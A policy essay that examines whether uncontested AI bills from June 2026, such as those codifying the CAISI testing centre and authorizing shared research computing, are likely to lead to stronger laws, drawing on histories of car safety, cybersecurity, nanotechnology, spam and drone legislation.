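Codifying the center would mainly protect it from abolition, which the administration has not attempted. The center has lost its director, communicates less with the public and no longer covers part of its former subject matter, and the bill would have prevented little of this. The bill would not require the center to publish, and it would leave the classified tests with the NSA.

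The provision that comes closest to addressing the problem guarantees the director a place in interagency discussions. This is a modest change, since Fall already attended technical meetings about Mythos, and being included does not oblige anybody to follow the director's advice. The duty to report to Congress may do more in the long run. Members such as Budd learned about the pause from a newspaper. An annual report would give them a regular occasion to ask what the center had found and who had acted on it.

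A firmer legal basis could also help the center recruit. Few researchers will leave a well-paid job for an office that may have a different name and mission within a year. The bill's special pay for up to 15 experts would also help. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let the center work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Congress would not give the center any power over companies. The authority to act on its expertise would remain elsewhere in the Commerce Department, which houses the center and ordered the export controls. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which a safety finding can hinder. A move might change which other advisers the center's director competes with, but the director still could not require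 a company to submit a model.

### Research computing without a statute

The National AI Research Resource, the shared computing program in the CREATE AI Act, is another test of whether legislation is needed. Its pilot has run since 2024 and continued after the repeal of the Biden order that launched it. Researchers could use the pilot while the act lapsed in one Congress and waited for a floor vote in the next.

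Other shared computing has also gone ahead. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities in ten southern and central states that will build and share large-scale computing for research. Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*, an article for the University of Kentucky's news service, quotes the university's president as saying the members have together invested $1 billion so far. The article does not mention any act of Congress.

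So such a program can start, and even survive a change of president, without a statute. A statute matters more for who gets access. The consortium's members are mostly large state universities that had already invested heavily, an average of about $67 million each if the $1 billion is right. A small college without that kind of money has no claim on the consortium, but the CREATE AI Act would open the national resource to it. A program that rests on executive decision can also shrink with little notice. Without a law, nobody has to decide whether to make the pilot permanent, and the committee's text would not force that decision either because it sets no deadline.

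### The cost of duties without money

Sponsors keep bills uncontested partly by leaving out the money. The audits suggest that agencies with no budget for a new duty tend to do it late, do it in name only, as the Department of Energy did, or not do it at all. Three of the five June bills most relevant to oversight would give NIST new work without specifying a sum: the documentation template, the research on marking AI content and the database of flaws. Under NIST's plan for fiscal 2027, staff outside the center would have to do that work with the same $45 million as before, worth less after inflation. NIST would have to take people off other AI projects or delay the new duties.

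Supporters of small bills can answer, with some justification, that a program is easier to fund once Congress has authorized it. House rules let members object when a spending bill funds a program that no law authorizes, though leaders often waive the rule. An authorization also gives a program's supporters a figure to cite and an agency's budget office a reason to request the money.

But CAISI's history only weakly supports the argument. Congress funded the center for fiscal 2026 without authorizing it in statute, and the administration then requested $28 million for it, still without a statute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in testimony that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The case for funding rested mostly on the AI models' capabilities.

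An authorization that is too low can even hold a program back. If the House bill becomes law at $20 million a year, appropriators who want to provide the full $28 million would have to exceed a limit that Congress had just set. Transformer reports that a procedural rule tied the bill to a $20 million ceiling from the House Appropriations Committee, which stopped members from adding more. The ceiling may also be why Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment. If so, fear of objections in the Senate had less to do with the low figure than the committee's debate suggested.

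Other repairs would cost almost nothing. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that a mandate name the agencies it covers, define which AI applications count and specify how to treat an agency that does not respond. The June bills already do the first, since they assign nearly every duty to NIST or the National Science Foundation by name. The bills could also include a sentence requiring an agency to tell Congress in writing when it misses a deadline, and why. This would put no burden on any company and need no appropriation, so it should be as easy to pass as the duties themselves.

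## Small laws that were followed by stronger ones

Agencies often carry out small mandates late or only in name, but even a poorly executed law can be followed by a stronger one. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, to set safety standards for them. Car makers persuaded the agency to weaken the standards. During a campaign for stronger regulation, Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, used the weakened standards as an example of what was wrong. In 1966 Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for every new car sold in the country.

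Defenders of incremental legislation usually expect something more orderly, in which each law works reasonably well and makes the next one easier to pass.

### How a first law could make the next one easier

A first law can make a second one easier to pass. An agency with a new task hires people, who become experts. Their work produces data, so legislators no longer have to guess how large a problem is. People and companies that benefit from the law lobby to keep and extend it. The law also sets a precedent, which makes it harder for opponents to argue that the government should stay out of the subject.

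Political scientists have developed parts of this argument separately. Charles Lindblom defended policymaking by small steps, mainly because officials can learn from each step and correct their mistakes. Paul Pierson, in his work on policy feedback, explained how a policy changes the politics around it, for instance by giving people benefits that they organize to defend. Michael Pahle, Jonas Meckling and colleagues applied similar reasoning to climate policy, arguing that early measures that make clean technology cheaper and build an industry around it can make stricter measures, such as a price on carbon, easier to pass later.

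Lindblom's small steps need not lead toward a particular goal, since their main advantage is that officials can change course. Pahle, Meckling and colleagues describe steps that someone deliberately orders to reach a later result. The ten AI bills of June 2026 look more like Lindblom's kind, because sponsors chose their contents based on what would pass.

The bills would still provide some of what the theory calls for, since CAISI would gain experts and the database of AI flaws would produce data. The bills would do less to create a constituency, because few voters or companies would fight to keep a documentation template.

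If a first law helped cause a second, there should be evidence of it, such as staff who worked on both, reused text, or lobbying for the second by groups that the first had helped. Without such evidence, the first law may just have come earlier.

### Safety standards for government cars, 1964

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat who led a House subcommittee on traffic safety, wanted the government to buy only cars that met safety standards. The House passed his bill by large majorities in 1959 and 1962, but it failed to pass the Senate. It passed in 1964 after Roberts made a deal with Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, that involved support for Magnuson's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. This account is from Weingroff's 2003 history for the Federal Highway Administration, *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*.

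U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which takes up less than a page, barred the government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that GSA required, and gave GSA a year to publish standards. Manufacturers could avoid the requirements by not selling to the government. GSA had been able to write such specifications since 1949 but had asked only for equipment that car makers already offered, so the law added little except an instruction and a deadline.

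On 30 June 1965, two months before its deadline, GSA published standards for 17 items, including seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb an impact. But it had weakened the standards while drafting them. According to Ralph Nader, the young lawyer who became the industry's main critic, GSA staff had expected to toughen their preliminary list of January 1965, but the agency let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers. Nader was hardly neutral, but Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* also reported that the manufacturers' association got the list softened. It added that the government had still insisted on better steering columns, padding and door latches.

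The standards affected more cars than the government bought. GSA bought about 60,000 cars a year, when 90 million were on the road, but Time reported that manufacturers made about six of the 17 features standard on all their models and raised prices by an average of $60. A purchasing rule can change what other buyers get because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one version than two.

| Date | What happened |
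|---|---|
| 1959 and 1962 | House passes Roberts's bill on government cars; Senate does not |
| 30 August 1964 | President Johnson signs Roberts's bill |
| 30 June 1965 | GSA publishes its 17 standards |
| 28 August 1965 | Johnson signs a provision urging states to adopt highway safety programs |
| 24 June 1966 | Senate passes binding standards for all new cars, 76–0 |
| 17 August 1966 | House passes its version, 371–0 |
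| 9 September 1966 | Johnson signs the car safety act and a separate highway safety act |
| 28 September 1966 | GSA's standards for government cars are due to take effect |

(The last date follows from the 1964 law, which delayed the standards for a year and 90 days after publication.)

The 1966 act became law 19 days before the 1964 law's standards were due to apply to any purchase. Members of Congress could judge how GSA had written the standards, but they had no evidence of how many lives the standards saved, so the 1964 law may have helped the 1966 act pass, but not by serving as a successful trial.

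### State safety programs, 1965

The second small law of the period is easier to link to what followed. In August 1965 Congress adopted an amendment by John Baldwin, a California Republican, saying that each state "should" have a highway safety program that met federal standards. The House version would have withheld federal highway money from states that failed to comply, but House and Senate negotiators removed that penalty. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, later said that this had left little more than "a pious statement".

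The negotiators wrote in their report that they expected the House Public Works Committee to check from time to time whether states were complying voluntarily, and to consider whether Congress needed to do more. The Commerce Department began writing standards with the states soon afterwards.

A year later, the Highway Safety Act of 1966 repealed Baldwin's amendment and replaced it with a stronger law. The Act changed "should" to "shall" and restored the threat to highway money. The programs covered much the same subjects, including accident records, driver performance, highway design and the detection of dangerous places. According to Weingroff, the House committee organized its report on the 1966 bill as a discussion of the Baldwin amendment, and was unhappy about what had become of it.

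This is good evidence that the first law led to the second. The same committee handled both, the later text expanded the earlier one, and members justified the change by pointing to the weakness of the earlier law. The change also came before the Baldwin amendment could have failed, because the states had until the end of 1967 to comply.

Congress could easily copy the negotiators' expectation of a review for the CAISI bill. A sentence in a committee report could ask members to check later whether companies had adopted the voluntary standards. It would cost no money and bind no company, though a later committee could ignore it.

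### Why Congress regulated all new cars in 1966

Congress would have been under pressure to regulate by 1966 even without the 1964 law. Traffic deaths rose from about 41,000 in 1962 to more than 49,000 in 1965. For two decades officials had answered complaints by pointing out that deaths per mile driven had fallen by more than half since 1940. That rate began rising after 1962, which made it much harder to defend the existing policy of persuading people to drive better.

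The election of November 1964 gave the Democrats their largest House majority since 1936, but Republicans swept much of Alabama and unseated Roberts. The 1964 law thus lost its main champion before GSA had written a final standard.

Ribicoff then opened hearings in March 1965 on the government's role in traffic safety, three months before GSA finished its list and eight months before Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his book on dangerous car design. The hearings ran for a year. Nader testified on 10 February 1966 that GSA was making a "mockery" of what Congress had intended in the Roberts law.

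In early March newspapers revealed that General Motors had hired a private investigator to find material that would discredit Nader. On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologized to him at a nationally televised hearing of Ribicoff's subcommittee. The book became a bestseller.

Johnson had promised a bill in January and sent it to Congress on 2 March, before Roche's appearance, so the scandal does not explain why there was a bill. The scandal probably helped make the bill as strong as it became. According to an online history of the act from the University of Delaware, the administration first asked only for discretionary authority to set standards. Ribicoff objected, and the Senate committee made the standards mandatory. The House added used cars, as well as trucks and buses already under federal regulation.

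The car companies gave up some of their opposition as the bill got stronger. *Automotive News*, a trade paper quoted by Weingroff, reported that they first wanted no bill, then one with discretionary powers and a leading role for a commission of the states. After the publicity about the detectives, they asked the House for mandatory standards, while still hoping to keep the commission involved. The paper also reported that House members toughened their version to avoid looking as if they had "sold out" to the industry. When the two chambers merged their bills, they generally kept the stronger provisions.

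The car bill passed 76 to 0 and 371 to 0 after its sponsors added duties until voting against it was embarrassing, whereas the AI bills passed unanimously in June 2026 after their sponsors removed anything that might draw an objection. An uncontested bill can regulate a whole industry if the public is angry enough and the companies are too discredited to resist.

The car companies wanted the states to keep a leading role, whereas many AI companies now want Washington to override the states. Each industry seems to have favored the regulator it expected to be less strict.

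### What the 1964 law contributed

Nader's complaint about GSA is the clearest link between the two car laws. The 1964 law helped his case mainly because it had worked badly. GSA's softened standards gave him a recent example of an agency writing safety rules to suit the car companies, and he used it in both his book and his testimony.

Opponents of new legislation also cited the Roberts law. On 2 February 1966 Howard Pyle, who led the National Safety Council, a private group that promoted careful driving, told Ribicoff that the law made further legislation on vehicle design unnecessary because GSA's standards were already changing all cars. Time's report that companies had adopted about six of the 17 features partly supports this. Ribicoff disagreed, and asked whether the industry would have accepted some of GSA's items if senators had not summoned it to testify. If he was right, the hearings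 were partly responsible for the spread of safety features.

The experts who mattered came from elsewhere. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor, had worked on traffic safety for New York State and hired Nader as a part-time consultant. William Haddon, the first head of the new federal safety agency, was a doctor who had studied accidents for New York's health department. In 1965, researchers at the Bureau of Public Roads, a federal agency that built roads and did not regulate cars, showed that taking drivers with repeated accidents off the road would barely reduce accidents the following year. The Commerce Secretary cited this finding against the popular belief that a few bad drivers caused most crashes.

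This partly supports the case for building capacity. Public research programs trained people and produced data that later helped Congress to regulate. But a state health department and a federal road-building agency ran those programs, and neither effort grew out of the 1964 law.

GSA's list may also have helped the new safety agency to start quickly. Congress required the first standards for all new cars by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the act became law, and the agency could start from the 17 items GSA had already published. The purchasing program seems to have faded after that. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, recommended that GSA "again undertake" advanced standards for government vehicles, above those required for everyone, which implies that GSA had stopped. A purchasing rule can test stricter standards before they apply to the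 whole market, but only if somebody keeps raising them.

Congress would probably have passed the 1966 act without the 1964 law, because the rising deaths, the hearings and the president's bill did not depend on it. The earlier law made the argument more concrete and perhaps sped up the first standards. The Baldwin amendment is more likely to have shaped its successor, though the same public pressure was also behind that change.

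### Cybersecurity laws from 2014 to 2022

In cybersecurity, Congress took longer to impose duties on companies and took more small steps first. NIST published a voluntary framework in 2014 to help organizations manage the risk of cyberattacks. That December, Congress passed a group of cybersecurity bills that nobody contested. It passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 and a law on the security of internet-connected devices that the government buys in 2020. The 2020 law took the same approach as the 1964 law on cars.

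The 2015 law encourages companies to tell each other and the government about cyber threats, but does not require them to. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it not to share.

Congress made reporting compulsory in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Once its rule takes effect, organizations that run essential services will have to report a serious incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law with the SolarWinds attack, in which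 hackers got into government and company networks through widely used software, and the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which ransomware shut down a major fuel pipeline. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added to the urgency.

The years of relying on companies' voluntary cooperation probably helped the 2022 law by letting officials and legislators argue that they had already tried the gentler method. The attacks had shown that this method did not give the government a full picture. The House committee used the Baldwin amendment to make the same argument in 1966.

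It is harder to show that the earlier laws built support for the later one. Business groups value the 2015 law because it protects them. They had no similar reason to want a duty to report, and when CISA proposed its rule, many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less work. Companies that support a law because it benefits them may well oppose the next one if it brings obligations.

### The reporting rule since 2022

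Congress left the details of the 2022 law to a CISA rule, which has yet to take effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for a final version. A shutdown of its parent department also delayed the work. The agency then aimed for September 2026, but the draft did not reach the White House for review until 1 October.

The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Reporting is still voluntary for everyone else, including the companies Congress meant to cover when it passed the mandate more than four years ago.

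Companies can still seek changes by requesting meetings with officials during the White House review, before publication, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a 6 October note from the law firm Wiley. Wiley suggests raising which organizations the rule covers, how soon they must report, what they must record, and how the rule fits with other reporting duties. The complaint about overlap has some merit, since a company under attack may have to file similar reports with several authorities while it is still trying to stop the damage. Officials could also use overlap as a reason to cut back the new duty.

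Meanwhile, on 9 November, CISA announced a more detailed form for its existing reporting system. The form asks whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking or an insider, and it describes attackers' behavior in the terms of a framework that security specialists already use. Mascellino notes that the agency did not say whether it would use the form for compulsory reports. Still, if the rule takes effect, CISA will already have a portal, common categories and some practice in reading reports, which is the sort of capacity that defenders of voluntary programs have in mind.

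CISA may not have enough people to read the reports after its recent staff losses, although Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was about to start hiring. A reporting duty informs an agency only if its staff have time to analyze the reports.

Sponsors could present voluntary flaw reporting for AI as a similar first step. Eight years passed between NIST's cybersecurity framework and the law that made reporting compulsory, and after 12 years companies were still waiting for the rule. On the same schedule, if Congress enacted voluntary flaw reporting for AI in 2027, it would make reporting compulsory in 2035, and the rule would still be pending in late 2039. That pace was slow for cybersecurity, and it would be much too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A serious incident could shorten the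 delay, as could a law that set out the reporting duties itself and left less to the agency.

### The lapses of the 2015 information-sharing law

Congress wrote an end date into the 2015 law, and the law expired at the end of September 2025. Since then, Congress has extended it for short periods through stopgap spending bills. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful" of lapses in two years. One extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A spending bill that House leaders released on 8 December would briefly extend the law again.

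Very few people seem to want the law to end. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it through fiscal 2035. A similar bill passed the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously in 2025 but did not reach the floor. Major business groups asked Congress in November to put a ten-year renewal in the defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

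The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee. Roll Call reports that he will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters says Paul has confused the 2015 law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and which Paul criticizes for past efforts to influence what platforms removed. Paul's concern about censorship may be sincere and common, but it has little to do with sharing signs of a cyberattack.

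The expiry date thus gave one chairman a chance to ask for something unrelated. The CAISI bill's five-year limit would likewise force its supporters to win consent again, from people who might by then want something in return. Sponsors accept end dates because they make a bill easier to pass. The feedback Pierson describes should help at renewal, since a law that works gains defenders. But the 2015 law has defenders in the White House, in both parties and across industry, and they have still not secured a long renewal.

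The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organizations that were considering sharing. He also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Short extensions keep the 2015 wording, so Congress is working to preserve the law rather than improve it.

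NIST now adds context to only some of the software flaws in its records, which Daniel blamed on a lack of money and staff. Those records are the model for the AI flaw-reporting bill, and the cutback shows that a voluntary system can shrink without anyone repealing it.

Renewal should become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who cosponsored Peters's simple ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

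### Nanotechnology: a research law with no successor

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Congress passed an act to fund research on it in 2003, when people had high hopes for the technology but also worried that very small particles might harm health and the environment. In the 23 years since, Congress has not passed a nanotechnology safety law.

The 2003 act resembles the June 2026 bills more than the early car and cybersecurity laws do. It supported research into a promising technology and put no safety duties on companies. Such a law gains supporters easily, but it mainly benefits researchers, who have more reason to lobby for further research than for rules. Some might fear that regulation would slow their field.

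We can't call the lack of a second nanotechnology law a failure without knowing how much harm such a law would have prevented. No disaster comparable to the Colonial Pipeline attack put nanotechnology at the top of the news, and regulators could apply general laws on chemicals and consumer products to the new materials. Perhaps Congress studied the risks and reasonably saw no need for a separate law, or perhaps nobody pressed the question.

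It shows that funding research is not enough to bring about regulation, so anyone who expects the CREATE AI Act to lead to duties on AI companies needs a further reason.

### How the cases compare

| | Cars | State highway safety programs | Cyber incidents | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Standards for government cars, 1964 | States "should" have programs, 1965 | Voluntary framework, 2014; protected sharing, 2015 | Research funding, 2003 |
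| Stronger law | Standards for all new cars, 1966 | States must have programs, 1966 | Compulsory reporting, 2022 | None |
| Time between | Two years | One year | Seven to eight years | None after 23 years |
| Crisis | Rising deaths, then the General Motors scandal | Rising deaths | SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | None on that scale |
| Agency | GSA had rarely used its existing power | Commerce began work on standards promptly | CISA built a reporting system but lost staff | Mainly a research program |
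| Industry | Opposed a law, then accepted mandatory standards | Less directly affected | Supports protected sharing; wants narrower duties | Had no new safety duties to oppose |

Each stronger law followed a crisis, and in the one case without a crisis, no stronger law followed. This fits the view that small laws matter less than events. It also fits a view more favorable to small laws, in which a crisis makes Congress willing to act for a short time and earlier laws determine how good a law it can write in that time. The car case gives this second view some support, because by the summer of 1966 members could draw on a list of standards, recent research and a year of hearings. But most of these did not come from the 1964 law.

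The time between laws varied too much for sponsors to predict how long to wait, and it depends on where one starts counting. President Truman held a national conference on highway safety in 1946, which produced a voluntary program for states and drivers. Binding standards for cars came 20 years later, so the two-year sequence was the end of a long period in which the government relied mainly on persuasion.

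GSA did not use the first law to argue for a second, but Congress passed one anyway because senators and outside critics argued for it. Agency capacity seems to matter more after a law passes. Congress passed the cyber reporting law in 2022, but a depleted agency and a long rulemaking have kept companies from having to comply.

Car manufacturers accepted mandatory standards only once they expected to lose the fight against them, and then concentrated on who would write them. The AI companies that endorse voluntary testing may do the same after a serious incident, but their current support for small bills is weak evidence of what they would accept then.

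### What these cases can and cannot prove

Small laws are sometimes followed by stronger ones. Binding laws followed the Baldwin amendment and the 1964 law on government cars within two years, but no stronger law followed the small one on nanotechnology.

These cases don't show how often a small law leads to a stronger one. The car and cybersecurity laws are well known partly because something important followed them. Many small technology laws were followed by nothing important, and few people write histories of them. Including one law that no stronger law followed corrects for this only a little.

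These cases also can't show what would have happened without the first law. The best available substitute is to check whether the later law borrowed text, staff or arguments from the earlier one. By that test, the Baldwin amendment contributed most to its successor and the 2003 nanotechnology act least. Shared text could still mislead, because the same sponsors might have written the same words without an earlier law.

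These cases also may not resemble AI. Car crashes killed tens of thousands of people every year, so evidence accumulated steadily and legislators could learn from it over time. For AI failures that are rare but very large, the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself, and a second law that needed a crisis to pass would then come too late.

A fairer test would take every technology law that Congress passed without opposition in a period such as the 1990s and follow each for 20 years, recording whether a stronger law came, what happened in between, and whether the drafters of the stronger law used anything from the first. This would not show whether the first laws caused the stronger ones, but sponsors who hope an AI bill will lead to a stronger law could see how often that happened with earlier technology laws.

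## Small laws that stood in the way of stronger ones

Some uncontested technology laws lead to nothing, and a few are worse because they remove stronger rules or make them harder to pass. This is called crowding out. It happens by law when a statute overrides stronger rules or forbids an agency to write them, and by substitution when a voluntary scheme takes the place of a statute that might have passed. It can also happen when voters or officials see some action and stop asking for more. The evidence is strongest for crowding out by law, because anyone can read the clause that blocked the stronger rules.

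### The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003

Between January 2001 and November 2003, junk email grew from 8% of all email to 56%, by one filtering company's count. *Junk E-Mail* (Smith, 2004), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, listed 36 states that had passed laws against it. Congress had been trying to pass its own law since the late 1990s, when each chamber passed a bill but they never agreed on a single text.

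California's spam law was among the strictest. From 1 January 2004, a company would have needed people's consent, or opt-in, before sending them advertising email, unless it already did business with them. The law covered marketing to or from any California address, so it would have affected companies across the country. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) reported that marketers lobbied Congress hard to override at least the most disruptive parts before they took effect.

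Marketers had not always wanted a federal law. In 2000 their trade group, the Direct Marketing Association, set up a list for people who wanted no advertising email from its members. Critics said most spam came from companies outside the association. In October 2002 the association agreed and said it would seek legislation.

The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act by 97 to 0 on 22 October 2003, and the House passed its version by 392 to 5 a month later. Both chambers approved the final text by unanimous consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Spam Bill Passed by Congress* noted that the bill would replace tougher state laws. The Act took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's rule was due to start.

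Under the federal act's opt-out approach, a company may email advertising to anyone until that person asks it to stop, and then has 10 days to comply. It may not disguise where a message came from or use a deceptive subject line. Courts can award up to $250 per email, and the worst offenders face up to five years in prison. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but recipients can't.

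The clause on state law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), overrides any state rule that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except where the rule prohibits falsity or deception. States kept their general laws, such as those on trespass and fraud. According to the Washington State Attorney General's *Federal Law*, Washington's spam law survived because it dealt only with false and deceptive messages. California's consent requirement did not survive, because it also restricted honest advertising.

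Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said the act "doesn't can spam. It legalizes it". The association of state attorneys general had also opposed it as too weak. The head of a Colorado email marketing firm was delighted to be free of the California law and said orders for January were already coming in.

It is harder to judge how much Californians lost. Spam had kept growing despite 36 state laws, and an opt-in rule would not have stopped senders who hid their identities or worked from abroad. It would have bound companies that obey the law, so Californians mainly lost protection from unwanted mail sent by legitimate businesses.

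Congress left the stronger ideas for later study. The act told the FTC to plan a national do-not-email list and allowed, but did not require, the agency to create one. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, had already said he would advise people not to bother signing up. The country still has no such list. The override is still in place after almost 23 years, and Congress does not appear to have amended it, since the U.S. Code lists only the 2003 act as its source.

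### The ban on rules for model aircraft

In the second example, the law restrained a federal agency instead of the states. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published voluntary safety guidelines for model aircraft hobbyists. When it began to regulate commercial drones in 2007, it left hobbyists under those guidelines.

In February 2012 Congress turned that practice into a prohibition. Section 336 of an aviation act provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The act defined a model aircraft as any unmanned aircraft flown for recreation and within the operator's sight. The FAA could still act against individuals who endangered other aircraft, but it could not set general rules for model aircraft.

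Small drones then became popular, and safety incidents increased. In December 2015 the FAA required owners to register, pay $5 and mark their aircraft with a number. The penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule and represented himself in court.

Taylor won in May 2017. The FAA had argued that older statutes already required all aircraft to register, and that the 2012 act aimed to improve safety. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh of the D.C. Circuit answered that the agency had never applied the older statutes to model aircraft. He accepted that registration might well improve safety, but the 2012 act barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote, adding that Congress was free to change the law.

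Congress restored drone registration in under seven months. *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation* (Roberson, 2017) describes the section of the defense authorization for fiscal 2018 that did this. The section was part of a 740-page act, according to the law firm Wiley's *Just in Time for the Holidays, Drone Registration is Back* (2017), so a must-pass bill can also repair an earlier mistake.

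On 5 October 2018 Congress repealed the whole ban, according to the Federal Register's *Removal of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2020), and replaced it with a narrower exception for recreational flyers who meet set conditions (FAA, 2019). The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) then proposed that drones identify themselves remotely, partly to help law enforcement. The old ban would have stopped the agency from applying such a rule to hobbyists.

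The ban lasted six years and almost eight months. Congress reversed it but not the spam override, probably because the court ruling gave members a specific problem to fix. An existing safety program stopped working on a known date, while drones were becoming more common. The FAA also deals with congressional committees regularly. The spam override removed a protection that had never taken effect, and an organized industry benefited from keeping the override.

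### Guidelines instead of a law on recombinant DNA

A voluntary scheme can also take the place of a statute, even if no clause in it blocks one. In the early 1970s scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that altered microbes might escape and cause disease, so they called for a pause on certain experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and set containment measures for each level.

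Laboratories that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to. Members of Congress tried to close this gap in 1977 with more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research wherever it took place.

Scientists and universities lobbied against the bills, complaining in part that states and cities might set stricter rules of their own. That autumn Kennedy withdrew support for his bill, citing new evidence that the risks were smaller than people had feared. The House bills of 1978 failed too. NIH began to relax its guidelines soon afterwards.

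Congress was arguably right to hold back. The feared epidemics did not happen, and NIH could revise its guidelines as evidence came in. A law written during the alarm of 1977 might have imposed outdated precautions for decades.

On a less favorable reading, Congress gave up authority that would have been useful later. No agency gained general power to license or inspect private genetic research, and regulators later relied on older laws about drugs, pesticides and plants. In 2024, when the House Science Committee considered the risk of customers ordering dangerous DNA sequences, its bill included only voluntary standards. A commission with nearly 50 years of experience might have handled that risk better, although it might also have become obsolete.

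The guidelines were probably not the main reason the bills failed. They gave opponents an alternative to point to, but the new evidence and the scientists' lobbying would have hurt the bills anyway. The favorable reading is therefore stronger given what Congress knew in 1978, though it partly depends on the danger having turned out to be small.

The case is also a poor guide to AI testing. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, on which most academic laboratories depended. CAISI has no comparable power over companies that raise billions from investors.

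Economists have studied this kind of substitution in theory. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that crowding out government rules may benefit society if companies make a genuine effort, though possibly less than the rules would. A standard objection among legal scholars is that voluntary programs discourage mandatory rules, and Inaraja Vera (2025) discusses this criticism in *Voluntary Regulation*.

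### Voluntary action and support for regulation

It is hard to tell from history whether a small measure crowded out a stronger one by satisfying the demand for action, because nobody records the campaigns that never started. Experiments can test this directly. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked whether companies can head off strict rules by adopting modest ones themselves.

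The study covered six environmental issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging and wind turbines. For tuna, the basic question was whether the government should ban its sale. Other versions asked people to suppose that either all or half of the fishing companies had voluntarily agreed to stay out of 20% or 40% of the waters where the fish live.

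Some participants already cared about the environment. According to the supplement by Malhotra and colleagues, 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, completed the survey in late 2013. The researchers also recruited people who had signed a climate change petition, members of the general public and two samples of government officials.

Voters, activists and officials all became less inclined to seek strict government rules when they read about fairly modest voluntary programs. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. CAISI has testing agreements with several of the leading American AI developers, so voluntary AI testing is probably closer to full participation than to participation by half the industry.

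Lower support for a strict rule may be partly reasonable. If every car maker promises 50 miles per gallon, a law requiring 60 achieves less than it would have without those promises. The questions also asked people to assume that companies kept their promises. The lower support is a problem only if people overestimate what the weak measure does.

### Nudges and a carbon tax

Another team of behavioral researchers tested for that mistake in six experiments published in 2019. They compared a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in most versions, with a green energy "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge would cost people almost nothing, but the tax would cut emissions far more.

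In the early experiments, participants imagined being policymakers. Some could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, some people decided on the nudge before they considered the tax. The researchers ran the same test on retirement policy, with automatic enrollment in a savings plan as the nudge and an expansion of Social Security as the costly policy.

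| Test | People compared | Support for the costly policy alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
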